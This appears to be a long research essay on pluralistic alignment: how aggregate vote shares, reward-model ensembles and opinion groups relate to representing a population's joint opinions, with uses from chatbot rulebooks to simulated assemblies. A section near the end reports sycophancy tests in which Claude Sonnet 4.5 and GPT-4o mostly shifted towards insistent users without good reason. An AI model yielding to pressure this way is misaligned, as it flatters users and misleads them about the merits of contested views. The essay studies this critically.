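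This may have mattered little for most of the rules, because people generally agreed. On the median statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" differed by 75 percentage points. But the public's rules did not make the model's opinions more representative. On political survey questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every ideological group than the answers of a model trained on Anthropic's constitution were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to answer more often. Rules can therefore have both groups' support without helping a model express either group's views.

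The researchers published the anonymized votes and the calculations behind the groups, so others can study the links between votes. Later exercises, including OpenAI's 2025 study and Anthropic's 2026 survey, also collected several answers from each person. Other researchers can look for groups in such data only if the released version shows which answers belong to the same participant.

### The number of groups and the missing votes

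Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree, because the silhouette coefficient compares each group with another. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, says that there is no single right way to detect groups. It adds that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns but gives predictable results that are easy to interpret.

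The number of groups also affects which statements succeed. If a statement is equally popular in every group, it needs 85% agreement to reach a score of 0.723 when there are two groups, 90% when there are three and 94% when there are five. A company that keeps the same cutoff while dividing people into more groups will get fewer rules.

Missing votes are a more serious problem. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on average on at most one statement in seven, so most of the table was filled with averages. If votes are missing at random and each person votes on a share *f* of the statements, filling the gaps with averages multiplies the correlation between two statements by about *f*. With *f* at one in seven, a correlation of 0.8 would shrink to about 0.11. A broad division can still show up because the software combines many statements, but weaker patterns may vanish. The correction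 for position doesn't restore them. For someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements, it would nearly triple their distance from the centre, including any part due to chance.

Votes in Polis aren't missing at random. Polis is more likely to show people statements that are new, popular or useful for placing them on the opinion map, and early participants don't see later statements unless they return. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc".

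Latent class analysis doesn't require filling in missing answers with averages, because a researcher can calculate the probability of a person's answers from only the questions they answered. Sparse data can be enough if opinions have a simple structure. *Preference Completion* (2015) studies people who choose between pairs of items, and assumes that *r* underlying dimensions explain everyone's tastes. With *d*₁ people and *d*₂ items, learning every person's preferences takes about *r*(1 + *d*₂/*d*₁) comparisons per person, apart from logarithmic factors. For two dimensions, 1,000 people and 275 items, that is about 2.6 comparisons each, though the logarithmic factors could raise the number considerably.

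### Matching vote shares with several reward models

Many developers have no table showing how each participant voted. Their data may show only how many annotators, the people who compare a model's replies, preferred each of two replies. In reward learning, a developer trains a *reward model* to give higher scores to replies that people prefer, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies. If 60% of annotators prefer reply A, a single reward model will usually score A higher, and the language model learns to avoid the reply that 40% preferred.

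Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small weighted set. Each reward model *rⱼ* has a weight *αⱼ*, and the weights add up to 1. The share of the set that prefers reply *y*₁ to reply *y*₂ for prompt *x* is

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)],$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Write *p*\* for the share of annotators with the same preference. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

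$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of replies. For example, if models with weights of 50% and 20% prefer reply A and one with a weight of 30% prefers reply B, the set gives A a share of 70%. If 65% of annotators prefer A, the squared error is 0.0025.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of viewpoints proportional to 1/*ε* is always enough. If we choose *k* annotators at random and give each one's preferences a weight of 1/*k*, the expected squared error for any pair of replies is *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). Some set of *k* viewpoints must do at least as well as the average, so 1/(4*ε*) viewpoints are enough. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, *ε* is 0.01 and 25 viewpoints are enough, no matter how many annotators or prompts there are.

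Finding a perfectly calibrated set is much harder than proving that one exists. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is computationally hard ("NP-hard") even with a single prompt and exact vote shares. One obstacle is that some combinations of shares are impossible. Suppose that 70% of people prefer reply A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Anyone who ranks the three replies can hold at most two of these preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%, but these add up to 210%. A fast way to find perfectly calibrated sets would also quickly identify every impossible combination, and identifying them is known to be hard.

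In practice they train the reward models one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares, then train each new one mainly to reduce the errors that remain. They tested sets of up to eight reward models, built from a small Llama model, on four collections of comparisons. Sets of two to four already had a lower error than any single model that always picks the same winner can reach, and the gains levelled off at about six. The reward models in each set also ranked new replies differently.

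These results are encouraging but limited. A single model that returned a probability for each reply could also match a 60-40 share, so the comparison doesn't show that matching shares requires several models. In one of the four collections, scoring models, not people, served as the "annotators". Another had only four annotators per pair, so even a perfect set of models would have an expected squared error of 0.0625 against the recorded votes when opinion is evenly divided.

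### Viewpoints that belong to nobody

A calibrated set of reward models can match every vote share with viewpoints that no annotator holds. Suppose annotators compare direct and cautious replies to one medical question and one legal question. Half prefer the direct reply to both, and half prefer the cautious reply to both. A set with these two viewpoints, each weighted 50%, is perfectly calibrated. An equally weighted set is also perfectly calibrated if one reward model prefers directness on medicine and caution on law, and the other prefers the reverse. Both of these reward models rank replies consistently, but neither matches any annotator's preferences.

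Something similar can happen within one prompt. Suppose that annotators rank a short, a medium and a long reply:

| | Half the annotators | The other half | Share who like medium best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | short, medium, long | long, medium, short | 0% |
| Population 2 | medium, short, long | long, short, medium | 50% |

The two populations are each evenly divided on every pair of replies, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish one population from the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same shares, and that pairwise data can't reveal how many people like each reply best. They aim to find some calibrated set of viewpoints, not to recover the annotators' true ones.

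The training procedure gives little reason to expect the reward models to match the true viewpoints. Each new model learns from the errors of the earlier ones, and those errors don't belong to any particular person. The models rank replies differently, so they are not copies of one another, but this doesn't show that any real person ranks replies as one of them does. The proof that a small set of models exists uses real annotators' preferences, which a developer with only vote shares cannot observe.

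Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing the viewpoints that disagree most with the population reduces calibration only slightly. Doing so could eliminate extreme viewpoints that are artifacts of training. But the test measures only disagreement with the population as a whole, so filtering this way might also remove the real outlook of a small minority.

The problem matters if each user talks to one model from the set for a whole conversation, or if the company describes the models as the public's main schools of thought. It doesn't matter if the company only wants varied replies to single prompts. Halpern and colleagues reasonably argue against fixed groups because people's preferences change with context and annotators who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. This is a reason to avoid relying on demographic labels, but it doesn't justify discarding the record of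 which judgements came from the same person.

### How many linked judgements are enough

The number of judgements a developer needs from each person depends on what it wants to learn. Two answers to the same question are enough to separate lasting disagreement from indecision. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a preference for one reply as 1 and for the other as −1, and define *lasting disagreement* τ as the variance between people's average answers. They prove that

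$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}),$$

where *D* is the chance that two answers disagree, either from different people or from the same person asked twice. On an evenly divided question, two people disagree half the time. If people never change their minds, τ is 1. If everyone answers at random, the same person also disagrees with themselves half the time, and τ is 0. In Bang and colleagues' survey, people moved to the other side of the scale in 8% of cases after ten days. At that rate, τ would be 0.84 on an evenly divided question. This calculation assumes that people don't simply remember and repeat their first answer, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

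An even split can also include people who have no preference but had to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that the developer can measure how many such people there are only by letting people decline to choose, as Polis does with its "pass" option.

Vote shares also fail to show how strongly people feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader, whose values for summaries of different lengths are:

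| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

Under a standard model of choice, in which people pick an option more often the more they prefer it, the medium summary narrowly beats each of the others, with 50.3% of votes, even though it has the lowest average value. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. Linking just two judgements by the same person allows a partial correction, because the linked judgements show how much people differ in how strongly they prefer one option to another.

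Recovering the whole ranking takes more comparisons from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when a developer asks each person to make the same comparison repeatedly. If Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options, the maximum number of repetitions must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), whatever the method. One of their methods usually stops early, so the average number stays constant however small Δ is. Still, even a modest number of repetitions would be a big change for some platforms. In January 2024, the data from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contained fewer than three votes per user on average.

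None of this identifies opinion groups. That requires linking each person's answers to different questions, and linking two answers is not enough even when there are only two groups. For example, the imaginary town's answers on car-free streets and parking charges could come from two equal groups that are each unanimous about streets and divided 90-10 on parking, or from two equal groups that are each unanimous about parking and divided 90-10 on streets.

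A third question can settle the matter. Suppose that the groups are equal in size, every question divides the town evenly, and answers are unrelated within each group. If *d*₁ is the difference between the two groups' "yes" shares on the first question, then

$$d_1^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}},$$

where *r* is the correlation between two questions. The correlation between streets and parking is 0.8. If views on bus fares have a correlation of 0.5 with views on streets and 0.4 with views on parking, then *d*₁ is 1 and the groups are unanimous about streets. If the last two figures are the other way round, *d*₁ is 0.8 and the groups are divided 90-10 on streets.

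*Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2020) gives the requirement for *k* groups as 2*k* − 1 yes-or-no questions, provided that every group has a different "yes" share on each question and that answers are unrelated within groups. Three groups therefore require five linked answers, and five groups require nine. Questions with more options can reduce the number. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) describes a case where three linked choices are almost always enough for a larger number of types.

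| Aim | Linked judgements per person |
|---|---|
| Find the share who prefer each of two replies | 1 |
| Separate lasting disagreement from indecision | 2, on the same question |
| Partly correct for strength of preference | 2 |
| Rank options by average value | Up to a number proportional to log(1/Δ), on the same comparison |
| Identify *k* groups from yes-or-no questions | 2*k* − 1, on different questions |

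These are the minimum requirements even with unlimited respondents. With real samples, groups that give similar answers are hard to separate, and *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) finds that the number of respondents needed can grow exponentially with the number of groups. The developer must also limit the number of groups in advance, because a model with enough groups can reproduce any pattern of answers by giving every profile its own group (*Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations*, 2023).

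Rankings contain more information than single choices, but short rankings may not be enough to identify a mixture of viewpoints. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) proves that rankings of *K* items almost always identify a mixture of *M* reward functions if *M* is no larger than ⌊(*K* − 2)/2⌋!, the factorial of (*K* − 2)/2 after rounding down. This guarantee covers up to six reward functions for rankings of eight items, two for six items and only one for four items. Participants in OpenAI's study ranked four replies at a time, so a developer looking for several viewpoints would need to link each person's rankings across prompts.

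With enough linked judgements, a developer can train a mixture of reward models directly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that estimate people's hidden types while training a separate model for each type. These methods improve on pairwise calibration by requiring each viewpoint to explain several judgements by the same people. Shirali and colleagues caution that one such method is complicated and has no guarantees.

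### Using groups that are already known

A company can use labels such as country or party instead of searching for hidden groups. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, give a language model a group's name and a set of questions, and infer the group's answers without asking any of its members. Their software starts with random answers and changes them one at a time. It tends to keep changes that make each answer easier for the model to predict from the others. They then put the final answers in the prompt as examples of the group's views, and the model answers new questions.

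These inferred examples worked about as well as real survey answers. The model predicted countries' most popular answers 71.7% of the time with inferred examples and 71.2% with real ones. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. To test whether coherence was responsible, Mahbub and colleagues changed some inferred answers at random until the set was equally accurate but less coherent. The model then did about eight percentage points worse on both tests.

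The results show that coherent examples help a model predict a group's majority views. But the correct answer in these two tests was always the group's most popular one. A model with a perfect score would give every Democrat the majority Democratic answer on each issue, which may be a combination that few Democrats hold. The coherence also comes from the model's own predictions, and prompted models often link opinions too tightly. Choosing the most predictable answers could strengthen that tendency, and a test that scores one question at a time would not detect it.

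The method also helped least for groups that seem least likely to share a single coherent outlook. It significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans compared with naming the group alone, but not for Independents. Predictions for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly, and those for Brazil became worse. Mahbub and colleagues found that human answers helped more on the questions where the model was least certain than on arbitrary ones, so a company with a small survey budget could start with those questions.

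### Variation within a group

Giving each group one fixed set of opinions makes its members far too alike. Even in the town with ten policies, where the groups are strongly opposed, only about a third of members agree with their group's majority on all ten.

A developer can restore some of this variation by picking a group with probability proportional to its size, then drawing each answer from that group's splits. As with political parties, this loses any correlation between answers within a group. Groups based on people's answers should do better than party labels, because software can choose them to account for as much of the correlation as possible. If the data show which answers came from the same person, the developer can measure the correlations that remain within each group. If these are still large, the developer can add more groups or return to modelling complete respondents.

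## Whether faithful representation requires the joint distribution

Linked answers cost more to collect than splits and are much harder to model, so developers need a good reason to want them. Williams and colleagues call matching each question's split "a low bar for success" and argue that a representative model must also reproduce the correlations between answers. The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

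1. Representing a population's disagreement means representing who disagrees with whom about what.
2. The splits do not settle who disagrees with whom about what.
3. Matching the splits is therefore not enough to represent a population's disagreement.

The second premise is a mathematical fact, because many joint distributions have the same splits. In the imaginary town, where opinion on car-free streets and parking charges is evenly divided, two residents chosen at random disagree on an average of one question out of two. That average depends only on the splits. How the disagreement is spread across pairs of residents also depends on the links:

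| | Agree on both questions | Disagree on one | Disagree on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of residents | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Pairs of simulated residents with independent answers | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Two residents of the town who disagree about parking agree about streets only 18% of the time, compared with 50% in the simulation. The simulation has as much disagreement on each question as the town does, but fewer pairs of people who disagree on both.

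Even if both premises are true, it follows only that matching each question's split separately is not enough for faithful representation. Matching something less than the full joint distribution might still be enough. The first premise is also open to doubt, because representing people can mean either describing them accurately or acting on their behalf.

### Acting for people without resembling them

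A politician can act for constituents without sharing any constituent's set of opinions. *The Delegate Paradox* (Ahler and Broockman, 2018) uses the example of Adam Schiff, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. The table shows how five of his constituents said they would have voted on five bills in 2009. The liberal position is 1 and the conservative one is 0.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Hypothetical moderate |
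|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Children's health insurance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic stimulus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean energy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obamacare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Schiff took the liberal position on every bill, which none of the five voters did, so he looks more extreme than any of them on a left–right scale. Yet a majority of the five supported each of his votes, and his positions match 18 of their 25 answers. A hypothetical moderate who opposed the stimulus would be closer to them on the scale but would match only 17. (Ahler and Broockman print an agreement of 0.64 for the moderate, but the votes in their table give 17/25, or 0.68.) The moderate's positions are the same as voter 2's, so a real constituent's opinions would represent this group slightly worse than Schiff's positions,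 which none of the five holds in full.

Ahler and Broockman found the same pattern across the country. They used six surveys from 2008 to 2016, with about 240,000 responses, to estimate majority opinion on each bill in every congressional district. Representatives who always followed their district's majority would still have looked much more polarized than the districts. But the paradox accounts for only part of the polarization in Congress, because the actual members were even more polarized. On average, Democrats voted with their district's majority 69% of the time and Republicans 52%.

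An experiment tested which kind of representation people prefer. Respondents answered 27 yes-or-no policy questions, and two months later they chose between two invented politicians with positions on four of the issues. One had a left–right score close to the respondent's but disagreed with them on all four issues, while the other agreed on all four but had a dissimilar score. Of 132 respondents, 66.9% chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A separate group was shown where each politician stood on a left–right scale, which made no clear difference.

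These results are a serious problem for the first premise. A representative who wants to agree with constituents as often as possible needs to know only the split on each issue, not which opinions go together. For the same reason, a chatbot can serve the public well without holding any real person's combination of opinions. The premise is much more plausible for a survey simulator, whose purpose is to describe people.

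### When the same people always lose

Two hypothetical towns of 100 residents each vote on ten questions, and "yes" wins every question by 60 to 40. In the first town, the same 40 people say "no" every time and lose all ten votes. In the second, the residents belong to five groups of 20, and a different pair of groups says "no" to each question. Five groups form ten pairs, and each group belongs to four of them, so every resident wins six votes and loses four. Both towns have the same splits and the same total agreement with the results, but only the first has a permanent minority.

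Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, propose that any given fraction of the voters should be able to influence at least about the same fraction of the decisions. One rule they study, Proportional Approval Voting, chooses the set of decisions with the highest value of

$$\sum_i\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1{u_i}\right),$$

where *uᵢ* is the number of decisions that voter *i* agrees with. A person's first win counts for one point, the second for half a point and the third for a third of a point, so the rule favours people who have won little.

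In the town with a permanent minority, the rule selects "yes" on six questions and "no" on four. A seventh "yes" would add 60 × 1/7, or about 8.6 points, for the majority but take 40 × 1/4, or 10 points, from the minority. In the other town, the rule selects "yes" on all ten, because everyone then gets their preferred answer on six. The rule can distinguish the two towns only if each person's answers are linked across questions.

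Chandak, Goel and Peters apply the same idea to a series of group decisions. If 40% of voters agree with one another in every round, those voters should approve of at least 40% of the decisions. A company that revises its chatbot's rules every few months could check this only by following the same participants, or at least the same groups, from one consultation to the next.

Proportionality isn't always possible when decisions depend on one another. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, 2024) gives an example with two voters and two proposals, where exactly one proposal must pass and each voter wants a different one. Each voter is half of the electorate and so has a claim to one of the two decisions. But whichever proposal passes, one voter will agree with both decisions and the other with neither. Under one of the paper's conditions, a group can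 object only if it could get its way by changing no more decisions than its share entitles it to. The losing voter can't do this, because changing one decision would pass both proposals or neither.

Proportionality also treats questions as interchangeable. A minority could get its way on whether a chatbot may discuss weapons because it had lost a vote about tone. Proportionality suits matters of taste or local priorities better than questions about serious harm.

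The original argument therefore holds in a narrower form. The separate splits are not enough to describe how people disagree across several questions, or to share out several decisions fairly among them, but they are enough for a majority decision on one question, as long as people's answers don't depend on the results of other votes and nobody is trying to compensate for earlier losses.

### Party loyalty and stereotypes

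Even in this narrower form, the argument assumes that links between opinions are worth preserving. If people hold certain views together only because their party does, as Converse's account suggests, those views may not share a reason. A developer might then see no point in preserving the combination.

Party loyalty affects the split on each question as well as the correlations between questions. Many people may support a tariff because their party's leader does, so an objection to reproducing correlations that come from party loyalty would apply equally to the percentage in favour of the tariff. A forecast of how people will vote should include both the splits and the correlations, whatever their causes. The objection is stronger when a model gives advice. Gun control and a carbon tax may have largely the same supporters, but that doesn't make support for one a reason to support the other.

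Ahler and Broockman's experiment suggests that people care about their departures from the party line, though it did not test whether party loyalty causes these combinations. For many respondents, the politician with a left–right score similar to their own would also have seemed to belong to their party. Most still chose the politician who matched the answers they had given two months earlier, so those answers were probably not just careless mistakes.

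A model that has learned how opinions correlate could also stereotype its users. It might infer from a user's support for car-free streets that they also want to pay more for parking, and answer accordingly. This inference would be wrong for one in ten of the imaginary town's supporters of car-free streets, and for more than four in ten if the correlation were typical of US political issues. A chatbot that needs a user's opinion should ask for it.

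The joint distribution includes people with mixed views in their true numbers. They disappear when a model exaggerates the correlations between opinions, as prompted models often do, or gives every member of a group the group's average opinions. A model that ignores the correlations produces too many people with mixed views. Developers can avoid both errors by using accurate correlations to describe populations, but not to guess an individual's opinions.

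### What each standard preserves

The possible standards for a faithful model differ in what they preserve and discard:

| Standard | What it preserves | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate splits | Support for each answer, and total agreement with any set of decisions | Whether the same people hold two views or keep losing |
| Splits and pairwise correlations | Also how strongly any two answers go together | Some patterns across three or more answers, such as how many people oppose every proposal |
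| Full joint distribution | The share of people with each profile | Reasons, strength of feeling, and whether people would answer the same way tomorrow |
| Opinion groups | The main divisions and each group's usual views | Links and variation within groups, and people between groups |
| Coherent personas | Consistency and, if the description is good, the reasons behind a set of views | How many people hold those views |

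Opinion groups summarize the full joint distribution, which surveys are rarely large enough to estimate. Coherence in a persona is a different kind of standard, because a persona can be coherent without resembling anyone in the population.

A simulation can have coherent personas and correct splits and still be badly wrong. In the version of the ten-policy town with realistic correlations, each policy divides residents 50-50, but only 2.6% of residents take the same side on all ten. If a developer created two personas, one for each side, and used them equally often, each persona would be consistent and every split would be correct, but the simulation would leave out the profiles of more than 97% of residents.

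A representative sample will also include people who contradict themselves. Suppose that 100 people all want a smaller budget deficit. Thirty of them want lower taxes and more public spending, 30 want only lower taxes, 30 want only more spending, and ten want neither. Lower taxes and more spending each have 60% support. If a developer requires consistent views and so removes the 30 people who want both, support for each policy falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%, which is no longer a majority.

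Some people also change their answers when nothing important has changed. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 US adults ten scenarios in which a chatbot could act in one of two ways. Participants saw each scenario twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time, and made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. They took an average of nine seconds longer on scenarios where their choice changed, which suggests that many were torn between the options.

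Which of these losses matters depends on what the model is for. Four uses illustrate the differences.

### One answer to one user

When a user asks whether their city should charge more for parking, the model should usually give an Overton response, which requires at least a list of the reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also stating how much support or certainty each view has, to avoid false balance, and this requires the split. Neither version requires data on how opinions on parking relate to opinions on anything else.

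In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argued that all such comparisons with a population miss what each user encounters. Users don't see the pattern of a model's answers across the public. They see one answer, which depends on the opinion they have just expressed. Write *v* for that opinion. The share of all replies to question *x* that give answer *y* is

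$$P_M(y\mid x)=\sum_v P(v)\,P_M(y\mid x,v).$$

The overall split of a model's replies can match the population's perfectly even if the model simply agrees with every user. If 60% of users want higher parking charges, 60% of its replies will favour higher charges, but no user will have heard another point of view.

Vishwarupe and colleagues make this point about the overall distribution of answers, but it also applies to the joint distribution. If users are representative of the public and the model repeats each user's opinions back on every subject, every profile will be exactly as common in its conversations as in the population. A model can therefore match the joint distribution, the most demanding statistical standard, and still be useless to someone who wants to understand the other side.

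In 198 short conversations testing the tendency to give in, a user stated a contested view and then insisted on it more strongly without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of them. Coders judged that it had a good reason, such as a new argument, for only 18% of its changes of position. GPT-4o moved towards the user in 81% of 100 conversations and had a good reason for 11% of its changes. Newer models have since replaced both, and the prompts deliberately put the models under pressure, so these figures don't show how often this happens with ordinary users.

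Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to acknowledge that a view is one of several, to point out where it conflicts with others, and to change its position only for a reason. Most of this requires knowing the arguments, not the percentages. Data linking each person's answers across questions could still help the model choose which arguments to present. In the imaginary town, a supporter of car-free streets might learn more from the five people who share that view but oppose higher parking charges than from someone who opposes both policies.

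### Separate views or whole packages

When asked a broader question, such as what the city should do about transport, the model can either describe the range of views on each policy separately or describe whole packages of policies that people support.

Packages are informative when opinions are closely linked. In the strongly divided ten-policy town, describing two camps would give a fair picture. With realistic correlations, the same description would fit few people exactly, and a reader might wrongly conclude that anyone who supports cycle lanes also supports everything else on the list.

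Separate views are therefore the better default. A model should add packages when the policies depend on one another, for example if parking charges would pay for the extra buses, or when the user asks what the political camps want. It should then give rough figures for how many people support each package and how many mix elements of both. Those figures require linked answers or a poll on the packages themselves. Without them, the model can still explain which policies depend on others, since that is a matter of budgets and engineering.

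### A long conversation in an adopted viewpoint

A user might ask a model to debate several subjects as a conservative, a Kantian or a typical resident of the town. The responses must be steerable and keep the same viewpoint throughout the conversation. Halpern and colleagues describe a system that chooses, for each prompt, whichever of several models best fits the user's stated preference. In a long debate, such a system would have to keep using the same model, or the viewpoint might change from one reply to the next.

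The minimum information the model needs depends on the viewpoint it represents. To argue as a Kantian, it needs Kant's ideas and the ability to apply them consistently, and a public poll would be irrelevant. To speak as a typical member of a group, it needs individual members' answers across all the questions, because few members may give the group's most popular answer to every one. To speak for the user, it needs the user's own answers.

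Companies could also offer ready-made viewpoints for users to choose from. Mitic and colleagues studied how well existing models would serve as these options. Their scenarios made people choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants to resign after a bad day. The chatbot can first talk through the user's finances and alternatives, or respect the user's decision and write the resignation letter. The researchers gave the same scenarios to AI models and compared the priorities of 23 of them with those of the participants.

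| Value | People who put it first | AI models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

On average, participants gave nearly equal weight to all the values except equity, which received slightly less. A persona built from those averages would have hardly any priorities, unlike many real people. People's priorities also did not follow a single scale. The first principal component accounted for 35% of the variation, and the minimum possible was 25%, because five weights that add up to 100% can vary in only four independent directions. One slider from "cautious" to "permissive" would therefore miss most of the differences between users.

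Mitic and colleagues calculated that a choice of two models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would suit people better than a choice of all 23 existing ones. This result should not be taken literally, because their main measure multiplies a person's weight for each value by the model's weight and adds up the products. Someone who gives autonomy 30% and every other value less would therefore get the highest score from a model devoted entirely to autonomy, though many people with such balanced priorities would probably dislike it. A company could make a better "autonomy first" option by finding people who put autonomy first and looking at how they answered the other questions.

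### A simulated assembly deciding on a package

A city might want to test a transport package on a simulated assembly before putting it to the public. This is a distributional use, but the assembly has to match the public in the share of people who hold each combination of opinions, as well as in the split on each question. Each member needs a position on every part of the package, because their vote depends on how many parts they support.

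The strongly divided ten-policy town shows the problem with matching each question's split separately. The table gives the share of people who would agree with four to six of the ten policies in a package, and so would find the package about half good.

| Package | Residents | Simulated assembly with independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten policies from one side | 1.3% | 66% |
| Five policies from each side | 90% | 66% |

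The one-sided package would delight nearly half of the town and appal nearly half, while the mixed package would leave almost everyone partly satisfied. In the simulated assembly, the two packages would get the same reception, so the city could not tell from it which one was the compromise.

The city therefore needs at least a set of linked answers to the questions in the package. A few hundred complete questionnaires would be enough for a rough test, and the city could draw the assembly's members directly from them. If the members are to debate before they vote, the city also needs evidence about how people respond to arguments, which even a perfect joint distribution of their initial opinions doesn't contain. Bang and colleagues' simulated people reacted to messages several times as strongly as real people did.

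An AI summary of the debate could reintroduce the problem that linked answers were meant to solve. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and colleagues finding that such summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of contributions. The city should count the members' votes itself rather than rely on a summary of their views.

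Detailed knowledge of people's profiles can also help someone manipulate a vote. In *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) built 1,000 imaginary committees from real answers to a 2020 US election survey. Each committee had 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and voted on 11 issues. The researchers then searched for ways of dividing the issues into packages that would defeat the majority as often as possible.

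They succeeded with every committee. In most cases, the package votes went against the majority on seven or eight of the 11 issues, and in the worst case on ten. To simplify the calculation, Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who was neutral on any issue. This left only about a tenth of the original respondents, so real committees may be harder to manipulate. Packages chosen at random did much less damage and usually produced a benefit overall.

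Jones and colleagues conclude that anyone who already has everyone's complete answers should follow the majority on each issue. This protects well against a dishonest organizer, but it doesn't help when the parts of a package depend on one another or when the same minority keeps losing. A city could also reduce the risk from a dishonest organizer by publishing the packages before it runs the simulation, then publishing the results for every package it tested.

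### One rulebook for everyone

A company that writes one set of rules for a chatbot can't reproduce the public's disagreement in those rules. If the rules banned medical advice for a random 40% of users, they would match a 60-40 split, but neither side would get the policy it wanted. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this kind of randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

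The rules can, however, specify how the model should handle disagreement. They might require an Overton response to contested political questions, or let users choose a viewpoint within limits. Both options reduce the number of questions on which one side has to lose, but the company still has to decide the rest for everyone.

The minimum information the company needs depends on what it wants from those decisions. If the questions are independent and the company wants as much total agreement as possible, the splits are enough. But most participants might still prefer the exact opposite set of rules, as in Baharav and colleagues' example of Anscombe's paradox. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites a Polis consultation in which the majority and minority groups disagreed on several statements, and the majority won.

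A company can find out whether the same people keep losing without the full joint distribution, by counting how many of the final rules each participant voted for and against. It could publish the results as a chart without revealing anyone's individual votes. If most people support about 80% of the rules, the disagreements are spread widely across participants. If one large group supports nearly all of the rules and a smaller group supports hardly any, the smaller group is a permanent minority, and the company should consider changing some rules in that group's favour. Where participants vote on only a sample of the statements, as on Polis, the company would have to use percentages and allow for chance.

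Even complete votes on individual principles may not show what people think of the set as a whole. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of ten principles that software had derived from human input. The first set came only from people's choices between chatbot replies. The second also drew on their written reasons and on general statements about how AI should behave. Of the 51 people who read both sets in full, 41 preferred the second for their own use. Another 50 people rated principles from both sets one at a time. Their average agreement was 4.6 out of 5 for the first set and 4.4 for the second, with no significant difference.

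People mentioned factual accuracy most often as a reason when they compared the complete sets, but it ranked only tenth out of 20 as a separate principle. They seem to have noticed what a set left out, which nobody can do by looking at one principle. Some of the contrast may arise simply because comparing two lists side by side brings out differences that separate ratings miss, especially when nearly every principle scores above 4.

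A company should therefore show participants two or three complete drafts as well as asking about individual rules. If the drafts differ only in the rules that affect one another, such as a set of safeguards for medical questions, participants can judge the combination directly, so the company doesn't have to infer their preferences from the correlations between their votes.
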